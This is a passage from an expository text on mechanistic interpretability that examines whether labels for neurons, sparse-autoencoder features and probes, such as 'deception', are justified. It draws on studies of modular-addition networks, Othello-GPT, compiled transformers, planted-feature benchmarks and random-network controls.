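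But different explanations can be equally short. "Add x and y, then add z" is exactly as long as "add y and z, then add x". Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether we should reject a quite different explanation because it needs one more neuron. An explanation's length also depends on the language it's written in. "Deception" is a single word in English, but defining it in terms of weights would take pages, and someone without the concept would need those pages. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals and prior knowledge, so they use the structure of the model's parts as a more objective substitute.

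### The choices behind a causal description

These results are a problem for someone who wants to replace labels with causal structure. To get a readable description, she has to decide which maps to allow, how much detail to keep and which inputs to test, and the causal facts don't determine these choices. If she chooses the description that best predicts new cases, she might end up with a label such as "deception" rather than a description in neutral symbols.

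A perfect score on the interchange test is weak evidence for a label if the map was flexible enough to match an untrained network. Someone who says a model has a variable for deception should report what kind of map they used, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and how well it worked on texts unlike its training texts.

Some claims are false for every choice of map. Suppose a layer passes on only x and y + z. The source inputs (4, 5, 0) and (4, 0, 5) then produce the same activation, so patching it into the base run on (1, 2, 3) must give the same output both times. If the layer held x + y, the two outputs would have to be 12 and 7.

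## Small networks with known algorithms

If several descriptions can fit one network, it helps to study networks whose correct description researchers already know, or nearly know. Researchers have reverse-engineered trained networks until little was left to explain, compiled networks from programs, and generated artificial activations from features they chose. In each case, they can check a label against what they know about the features or the algorithm, instead of relying on their impression of the label.

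### Adding with waves

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the numbers start again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

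The network begins by turning each number into waves. For a number a, it produces cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w sets how quickly the wave repeats. On a 12-hour dial with the slowest wave, each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). The network then combines the two pairs by the rules of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

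sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The result, (0.87, 0.5), is the position of one o'clock. Finally, every candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Here the correct answer, 1, scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 score nearly as high, at 0.87. A second wave that repeats five times as fast gives these neighbours −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the correct answer and to at most 1 for any other. The real network used five such waves.

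Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those frequencies cut its error measure by 70 per cent. They also found ten directions in the layer before the output, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only the part of the activations along these directions halved the error, while keeping only the rest made the network do worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

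The first layer contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used. If it had been labeled, the input claim would have been true but the use claim probably false. In a language model, it would be much harder to notice that later layers hardly use such a direction.

The explanation consists of sines, cosines and sums, with no everyday concepts, and it predicts things that the network's answers alone don't show. For thousands of rounds of training, the network had memorised its examples and did badly on new pairs. But when Nanda and colleagues tested it using only the five frequencies, they saw the general method forming well before the answers to new pairs improved. This is a good case for describing causal structure without human vocabulary, although the explanation took a lot of manual work on a network that solves one small problem with one circuit. Nanda and colleagues point out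 that larger models have many more circuits and that the measures they used are specific to this task.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks trained on modular addition also arrange the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) traces this pattern through seven earlier studies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of waves in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. But we can't work out how a network adds the numbers from the circle alone.

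Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two networks that both had circles and both solved the task. They called the method above the clock, because it adds angles, and concluded that one network used it. The other seemed to take the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and to check which slice of the disc it fell into. They called this the pizza. On the 12-hour dial, the two methods give these intermediate results:

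| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.07) |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.93, −0.25) |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | (0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) |

The clock sends both sums that equal 1 to the same point. The pizza sends them to opposite sides of the disc, but on the same line through the centre, so a step that ignores the sign can still recognise the answer. The pizza can't distinguish the answers for pairs of numbers opposite each other on the dial, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their averages all land on the centre.

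The second network had this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, it answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, failing at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another. For a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The two networks apparently used different algorithms to solve the same task from the same circular layout.

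Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They downloaded the trained networks of Zhong and colleagues and analysed the first-layer neurons in groups that shared a frequency, rather than one at a time. The supposed clock network had the same disc as the pizza network, with two numbers accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to these neurons.

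They also proved that this should happen if each neuron receives one wave for a plus one wave for b, with the same shift in both. The neurons of one frequency then carry only the sum of the two points, so the clock's intermediate result can't occur at that stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the trained networks they tested nearly always met these conditions. Nanda and colleagues had originally modelled most neurons as products of waves, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that plain sums fit the first layer better, with products appearing only later.

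Whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of abstraction, as Sun and Toneva argue about equivalence. The networks' outputs still differ, since the strength of the correct answer depends much more on the distance between the numbers in one network than in the other. But "clock" was a claim about an intermediate step, and the first layer does not support it. The label misdescribed that step even though it had passed several tests on a one-layer network with a known task and every input available.

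### Black and white, mine and theirs

Unlike the description of modular addition, descriptions of Othello-GPT use human concepts, and researchers disagreed about which one to use. The model predicts moves from a list of earlier moves, without being given the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes got about 20 per cent of squares wrong. More flexible nonlinear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

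This looked like evidence that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Also in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes had an error below 1 per cent in the later layers when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move.

Suppose the value along a direction is +1 for "mine" (a disc belonging to the player about to move) and −1 for "theirs". For a black disc that stays on its square, the value alternates between +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Over a whole game it averages close to zero, so a linear probe for "black" gets almost no signal from it. A nonlinear probe can succeed by combining the value with whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can likewise translate between "black" or "white" and "mine" or "theirs". A spectator would naturally say "black", but the model predicts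 moves for both sides, and the rules for a legal move are the same for both once the discs are sorted into one's own and the opponent's.

The interventions support the same choice. Li and colleagues had already changed the activations so that their probes read a chosen disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of mistakes per board from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't simply have been recalling games from training. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results with a far simpler edit, which shifted the activations along the "mine" direction.

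Someone who called that direction "black" would expect the push to turn a disc black every time, and would be wrong whenever white was about to move. "Mine" gives the right prediction on every turn. This difference in accuracy does not depend on anyone's interests, even if the choice of a gloss partly does, as Egan holds. It does depend on asking for a single direction, since a flexible enough map can also recover "black". But a label that works only with such a map is a worse description of the direction itself.

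The label "belongs to whoever moves next" leads to all the same predictions as "mine", but it doesn't suggest that the model regards itself as a player, which "mine" might. The probes and interventions can't distinguish between the two labels, so the content claim remains unresolved.

### Programs turned into networks

Researchers know the rules of Othello but had to discover how Othello-GPT represents the board. They can remove this uncertainty by writing the algorithm first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One step marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, and an attention step averages the marks so far. For the text "x a x x", the results are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75.

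Tracr compiles a program into a network's weights and records where in the activations it puts each variable. If a researcher labels one part of the activations "this letter is an x" and another "fraction of x so far", she can check both labels against that record. The program also sets the role each variable plays in the computation, so these networks are useful for catching methods that give wrong answers. A method that passes might still fail on a trained network. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the activations, but training may pack many variables into overlapping directions and leave no record of them.

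### Planted features

To study overlapping directions, researchers generate activations artificially. They choose a set of directions to represent concepts and add together a random few for each example. They then train an SAE on the results and check whether it recovers the chosen directions. A common measure is the cosine between a chosen direction and the closest learned one, which is 1 for a perfect match. If the chosen directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the SAE learns (0.71, 0.71), the cosine with each is 0.71. The learned feature would be active for both concepts, so a label naming only one would be incomplete.

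Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proposed a training method called Group Bias Adaptation, which controls how often groups of SAE features are active. In the 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified form of it recovers every planted feature when the data meet certain conditions. In their experiments, success depended heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, report these figures from a test with 128 planted features, where a match required a cosine of at least 0.9:

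| Method | Setting | Planted features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | keeps the 20 largest values per input | 98.4% |
| TopK SAE | keeps the 50 largest values per input | 23.4% |
| Group Bias Adaptation | covers the full range of activation frequencies | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation | covers the wrong range | 3.9% |

The planted features don't explain these drops. A researcher who had only the TopK SAE with 50 values would have missed about three quarters of the 128 real features. If she were studying a language model, she wouldn't know which of the two TopK results she had.

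How well an SAE rebuilds the activations apparently doesn't show whether it has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features in activations with 100 positions and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. Three popular designs explained between 67 and 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two kinds of data.

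In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on data in which some features occurred only together with others. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered the full set of planted features. The closest learned directions typically had cosines of 0.5 to 0.7 with the planted ones, below the 0.95 the test required, and about ten times too many features were active on each input. Theory had predicted that paired features would merge into one, but they did not.

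Comparing such percentages across studies requires care. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites recovery rates of 99.9 per cent for one design and 0.03 per cent for another, and warns that the rates in this literature come from different data and matching methods. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, pairs each learned direction with a planted one and averages how closely the pairs align. A direction halfway between two planted ones scores 0.71 by this measure, but would score zero if a match required at least 0.9.

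It is also unclear how much language models resemble the artificial data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that SAEs recover all the planted features only when extremely few are active at once, and nobody knows how many are active in a language model. The artificial activations are also built as sums of separate directions, and it is a hypothesis that language models' activations have this structure. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat the recovery figures as evidence of sensitivity to settings, not as a ranking of methods for language. In one respect, though, the artificial data make the task easier for SAEs, because there is a correct list of features to find. If an SAE can fail to recover that list even then, a sensible English label on one of its features is weak evidence that the model uses that feature as a unit.

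### Roles and fillers

A list of features also omits how they are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so simply adding one direction per word gives the same activation for both. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, whose doubts about concepts in neural networks came up earlier, proposed a remedy. Each word is a filler, each position is a role, and the network multiplies the two before adding. Let cats be (2, 1) and dogs (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, and writing subject values in the first column and object values in the second, we get:

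cats chase dogs = [2 1; 1 3]  dogs chase cats = [1 2; 3 1]

The semicolon separates the rows. A plain sum of the two nouns would have been (3, 4) both times.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks develop role-filler structure without being designed to have it. They trained small networks of four kinds to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. For each network, they fitted a role-filler formula to its activations, then replaced the activations with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network. If the network still produced the correct list, the formula had captured the information needed to produce it.

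The formula nearly always worked when the roles were right. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, average accuracy was above 99 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task and 97.3 per cent in the other. When roles counted only from the left, the formula did badly for recurrent networks that reversed lists, for which the distance from the end matters more. Without any positions, it failed on every task except sorting letters alphabetically, where it worked well because the original order is irrelevant. As with "mine" and "theirs", only some of the reasonable descriptions fit the network.

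However, a description that counts from both ends includes counting from the left, so it would succeed even if a network counted only from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to show that some role-filler structure is present. They did not try to establish which one, which is an important gap for someone choosing labels.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted similar formulas to recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-item sequences. The networks gave the right output from the formula 99.97 per cent of the time. Zhang and McCoy also used the formulas to calculate linear probes, SAEs and patching interventions without training or running them in the usual way, and most of these substitutes performed about as well as the originals. So when a probe, an SAE and a patch all support the same label, their results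 may be less independent than they seem, because one underlying structure can produce all three.

### The same test on language models

Role-filler formulas are the clearest example of a method that moved from small networks to large ones. McCoy and colleagues applied them to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI language model, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, running short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the input with the formula's output. When they used roles suited to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

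They also edited single components. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they subtracted the component for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually responded as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. This is much stronger evidence for a claim about a component's role than a list of top contexts, because the label "object adjective" correctly predicts the effect of changing the component.

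Zhang and McCoy's formula fitted language models less closely than it fitted the small networks. At the full stop of a simple sentence, it explained over 60 per cent of the variance in three language models' activations, compared with about 94 per cent in the recurrent networks. The remainder may be noise, or it may be information that the models had no reason to use in these sentences. McCoy and colleagues think that language models implement symbolic structure only approximately, which is close to what Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, argued in 1988.

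The roles that fitted best also varied between settings. In seven language models, roles based on word order fitted full stops after complicated sentences much better than roles based on grammatical position. In the six tasks, task-specific roles fitted best. A label such as "subject" that fits well in one setting may therefore not be the right one in the other.

All of these inputs followed templates, and the researchers supplied the roles themselves, which they could do because arithmetic and grammar have obvious candidates. Deception has no agreed list of roles to try, and researchers can't test every possible input as they can with 12,769 sums.

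Even with good candidates, a formula can fit closely without being a system of roles. It might be a lookup table that stores "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while fitting the formula, then tested it on them. They first tried the test on networks whose structure they knew, and it correctly separated those that combined roles and fillers systematically from those that didn't. GPT-OSS passed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, arithmetic, the formula had closely reproduced the model's answers but did not clearly beat chance on new combinations.

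## Labels tested against inputs

Researchers don't know in advance what most units in a language model represent, and they have no obvious list of roles to try. They can still test the input claim, that a unit is active when, and only when, the concept is present. They run texts through the model, record where the unit is active, and compare this with where the concept appears.

### Scoring a label

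An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another check them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They had GPT-4o-mini write a top-context label for each feature from up to 15 passages. They then collected 50 test passages on which the feature was active to varying degrees and 50 random ones on which it wasn't. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini, the judge, used only the label to predict which of these passages would activate the feature.

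The score is the share of correct predictions. If the label is "deception" and the judge accepts 45 of the 50 active passages and 5 of the 50 inactive ones, it is right 90 times out of 100, so the label scores 0.90. Guessing would score about 0.50. Researchers call this detection scoring. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those words activated the feature.

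EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that using these methods with an open model to label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the labels resembled those that people wrote. But many labels are mediocre. When EleutherAI scored more than 7,000 features from two SAEs, the average score was 0.72, and only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8.

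Even a score of 0.90 overstates how reliably the label picks out activating passages in ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the feature and very few ordinary passages do. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 200. Out of 10,000 passages, 50 activate it, and the judge in our example would accept 45 of them. It would also accept a tenth of the other 9,950, which is 995 passages. Only about 4 per cent of the 1,040 accepted passages would activate the feature.

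Some researchers use a stricter formula. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, combine the share of active passages that the judge accepts, r⁺, with the share of inactive passages that it rejects, r⁻:

score = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

A label so vague that it fits every passage gets 0 instead of 0.50. But the label in our example still gets 0.90, so this formula doesn't solve the problem of rare features. Neither score shows whether the label is wrong or the unit misrepresents its input.

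### What top examples leave out

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT. A neuron's sentences often shared an obvious theme, but when the researchers took sentences from a different dataset, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. The ten sentences that most activate a neuron are a tiny, extreme sample. If the neuron responds to several things, which ones dominate that sample depends on the texts searched.

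Two years later, Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the highest-scoring labels. According to McCann's summary of their work in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), a high score also didn't necessarily predict the effect of changing the neuron's activity.

Detection tests now usually include weaker activations as well as top ones, but a label can still pass them while being too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on letters from banks, and a model labels it "messages about money". All of its top examples fit. The random inactive passages are mostly about unrelated subjects, such as recipes and football, and the judge correctly rejects them. The label gets a nearly perfect score, although the feature is inactive on messages about wages, lottery tickets and unpaid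 rent. Testing the label on inactive passages about money would reveal the error. McCann cites a proposal by Ma and colleagues to catch such errors by choosing inactive passages that resemble the active ones.

A feature may also be labelled with a concept when it responds to a word that often accompanies that concept. Wang and colleagues give the example of a feature active on "wait" when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. "Backtracking" would be a natural label, but the feature is also active on "wait" in texts without reasoning, such as "Please wait by the entrance", and a model can backtrack without using the word. When they removed such cue words from the texts, two standard kinds of SAE detected less than 5 per cent of the backtracking. An SAE they had trained on the average activation over a stretch of text, rather than on single words, detected 66 per cent.

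They also checked how common high-level concepts were among 1,000 randomly chosen features of each SAE. A feature passed if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In a standard SAE, 17.2 per cent of the features passed, compared with 34.8 per cent in the one trained on averages. So an abstract label on a standard SAE feature may fit no better than a simpler one, such as "the word 'wait'".

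### One label, a hundred features

McCann uses the term "descriptive collision" for a label that fits a feature but fails to identify it, because it fits many other features too. He reanalysed 722 features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which people had labelled for an earlier study. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features.

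Picking out one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features. The label "plural nouns" was shared by 101 features, so if someone reports that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" for some task, we don't know which one they mean.

If two features labeled "plural nouns" are active on different passages, the claim "active if and only if the passage contains a plural noun" must be false for at least one of them. The people who wrote the labels sometimes added notes, which describe one "plural nouns" feature as active in algebra, another in scientific texts and a third in any grammatical position. The label is too broad for at least the first two.

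Detection scoring can't reveal the problem because the judge never compares a feature with its neighbours. McCann proposes a discrimination score that makes this comparison. The judge sees pairs of passages, one that activates the feature but not a similar feature, and one that does the reverse. It then uses the label to decide which passage activates the feature. If both features were labelled "plural nouns", the judge could only guess, and the score would be about 0.5.

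McCann has not yet run this test on a model. He expects collisions to be at least as common among labels written by models, but he has not tested this either. Many of the 722 features concern the grammar of singular and plural, so a random sample might show fewer collisions.

### Exceptions with a feature of their own

A label may also fail because a narrower feature activates instead of the labeled one on some inputs. David Chanin and colleagues found this problem, which they called feature absorption, when they studied how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letter of a word. One SAE feature seemed to stand for "starts with S", and its top examples all fit that label. But it was inactive on "short", which had its own feature.

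The sparsity penalty causes this. Let the direction for "starts with S" be (1, 0), and let (0, 1) stand for everything else about "short". The model's activation on "short" is then (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild it from two features with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. Or it could learn a "short" feature that points along (0.71, 0.71) and use that alone, with a value of 1.41. The second solution uses fewer features and has a smaller total, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on "short", even though the activation has a component of 1 along (1, 0).

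A feature's top examples never include inputs that fit its label but don't activate it, and random inactive passages seldom do. For example, a "deception" feature could respond to lies in novels, diplomacy and poker but not to phishing emails, because the SAE had learned a separate feature for phishing. Someone who used the "deception" feature as a lie detector would miss those emails, though a probe trained on the same activations might catch them.

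### Features that don't come back

If researchers retrain an SAE from different random starting weights, some of its features disappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data and settings, and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few features were near this average. Most reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

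Labels for unstable features were about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation much more often than labels for stable features. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with an accuracy of 0.88. Stable features also got 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores. Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for the fact that they were active less often.

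The unstable features had different directions in each SAE, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not simply noise. Two SAEs seem to divide this region along different axes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) likewise reports that individual features changed between retrained SAEs while measurements based on the whole SAE stayed nearly identical.

The input claim may hold for a label on an unstable feature, because that claim is about one feature in one SAE. But it is harder to argue that the network itself has such a unit if retraining the SAE would have produced a different set of features. A feature's reappearance across SAEs is better evidence that the network has the unit, though not conclusive. All 96 SAEs had the same design and training data, so a feature might recur because of these rather than because of how GPT-2 computes.

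### Networks that have learned nothing

A more direct way to find out whether label scores reveal anything about a network's learned computation is to score labels for a network that hasn't learned any. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random model:

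- the model with its original starting weights, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at the input, left in place

A further control replaced the trained model's embedding of each word with new random numbers every time the word occurred, so that no word had a consistent effect.

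A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labeled 100 sampled features from each SAE, and the labels were scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the control with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones.

A network that has learned nothing can still have features with good labels, because even with random weights it turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An SAE can find a direction for "span", and the label "the word 'span'" will then predict the feature's activity very well. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. The trained models therefore had more abstract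 features, but the average label score did not show this difference.

In a forum discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several contributors blamed the scoring method, because features for single words are the easiest to label and predict and so raise the average for a random network. One contributor was willing to bet that features from random networks would be much worse. Anthropic researchers had tried SAEs on a random one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-word features and others that they could not make sense of, and concluded that training had given the normal model a richer structure. On this view, a label score measures only whether a description predicts activity, and was never meant to show that a network had learned a computation.

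That seems right, and Heap and colleagues largely agree, since they don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. But the reply limits what we can conclude from a high score. The label "the word 'span'" may be as accurate an input claim about a random network as about a trained one. A high score therefore can't be evidence for a role claim, because a random network hasn't learned to do anything with the word. Researchers who cite high average scores to show that an SAE has found a model's own concepts need further evidence.

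### The dead salmon

Probes face the same difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested so many spots that some passed by chance.

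A version of BERT with random weights gave a similar result. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found several directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for testing many directions would probably remove these. It would not help with a probe that does much better than guessing on a random network, so the researchers proposed comparing a trained network with many random ones:

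p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine of them do, it is 10/101, or about 0.10, and the usual threshold of 0.05 would rule out any claim that training made a difference. They applied this test to three kinds of probe:

| Property that the probe predicts | Trained network compared with a simple baseline | Trained network compared with 100 random ones |
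|---|---|---|
| whether a film review is positive (BERT) | better at every layer | no layer clearly better |
| a word's part of speech (BERT) | better | only the middle layers clearly better |
| a place's latitude and longitude (Pythia) | better even at the embeddings | clearly better by the final layers |

Positive reviews contain words such as "wonderful", and a random network passes on enough information about which words occurred for a probe to use, so the first row doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. In the third test, the random networks kept their trained embeddings, and a probe on these embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. The figure fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers and was slightly higher after the trained layers than for the embeddings alone.

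A "deception" probe trained on phishing emails and honest ones should also work on a network with random weights, because phishing emails contain words such as "urgent" and "verify". The probe could still detect emails of this kind. To argue that the trained network computes whether an email is deceptive, the researcher would have to report how much better the probe does on that network than on random ones.

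### Random SAEs on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, along with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In a third version, the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each feature is active, stayed fixed.

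Korznikov and colleagues scored the labels of 200 features from each SAE by detection. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Some of the soft-frozen features had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness". In another test, they looked for the single feature that best predicted a property such as a text's language or sentiment. Ordinary SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.69. They suspect that the large number of features explains this, because among 73,728 features a few will match almost any property by chance.

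The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, though. This model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any particular target direction. Training can raise this to about 0.6 by moving the random direction as far as the limit allows. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what a label score measures. The version with a random encoder is a fairer test of labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7.

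Still, directions that had to stay near a random start did almost as well, so a score of 0.90 does not prove that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that researchers who propose a new kind of SAE first show that it clearly beats the restricted versions.

### Concept vectors for mathematics

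Word counts may also explain much of what a concept's direction responds to. This is difficult to check for "deception" or "joy", since nobody has an exact list of what falls under them. Mathematical concepts have exact definitions, and Gangloff (2026) used them in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* to find out which relations between concepts such directions preserve.

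Gangloff had a language model write texts about 201 mathematical concepts. For each concept he averaged the activations on its texts and subtracted the average over all concepts. He calls the result a concept vector. He then drew a graph of which structures include which others. Every abelian group is a group, for example, but not every group is abelian. (A group is a set with an operation such as addition, and it is abelian if the order of the operation makes no difference.)

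The vectors reflected how close two concepts were in this graph. On a scale where a text about a concept scores 1 on that concept's vector and an average text scores 0, texts scored 0.42 on the vectors of more general concepts three steps away and 0.26 on those five steps away. The frequencies of words and word pairs in the same texts gave a similar pattern, and nothing of the vectors' pattern remained once Gangloff removed what these frequencies could explain. The frequencies were also better at identifying a text's concept, ranking a text about the concept above another text 98 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 79 per cent for the vectors.

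The vectors did not reliably show which of two concepts includes the other. A text about abelian groups is also about groups, so it should score higher on "group" than a text about groups in general scores on "abelian group". This held for only 54 to 59 per cent of 520 pairs, which was not clearly better than chance.

They also did not track which objects fall under a concept. The integers form an abelian group under addition because the order of adding doesn't matter, as in 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. The rearrangements of three objects form a group that isn't abelian, because swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from making those swaps in the opposite order. Yet texts about the rearrangements scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers. "Abelian group" is therefore wrong here as a description of when the vector is active, and "topics near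 abelian groups" would be more accurate.

The models did have the missing information. A probe that read activations at the end of statements such as "x is an abelian group" usually distinguished true statements from near misses, even for structures it hadn't been trained on. It ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85 per cent of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 98 per cent in one with 32 billion. Gangloff also built another vector from activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is x an abelian group?". This vector ranked members of a structure above non-members 82 to 89 per cent of the time on such questions, but it still failed on most of the closest contrasts in ordinary texts.

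So the failure came from how Gangloff had built the original vectors, and choosing different texts and positions recovered part of what was missing. He suggests that vectors for concepts such as emotions may have similar gaps that nobody can see, because they have no exact structure to be compared with. A "deception" vector, for instance, might respond to anything related to deception, including a police leaflet on how to avoid fraud.

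### Categories without a human name

All these tests start from words people already have. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a method that compares the part of an image that activates a neuron with a fixed list of labelled objects. It found, for example, that a network trained to recognise hangars and airfields had a neuron for aeroplanes. But the method can only return the best match on its list, which may not include the right concept. Adding more words may not help, because several descriptions fit the same part of an image. Räz writes that the network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see an aeroplane. He thinks artificial images, such as ones of shiny tubes that aren't aeroplanes, could separate some of these descriptions.

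In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) asks what follows if a network relies on categories that no person has. He prefers not to attribute concepts to neural networks, partly because they make strange mistakes. He proposes that they instead develop functional concept proxies, internal structures that give a network some of the abilities that concepts give people but fail in ways that real concepts would not.

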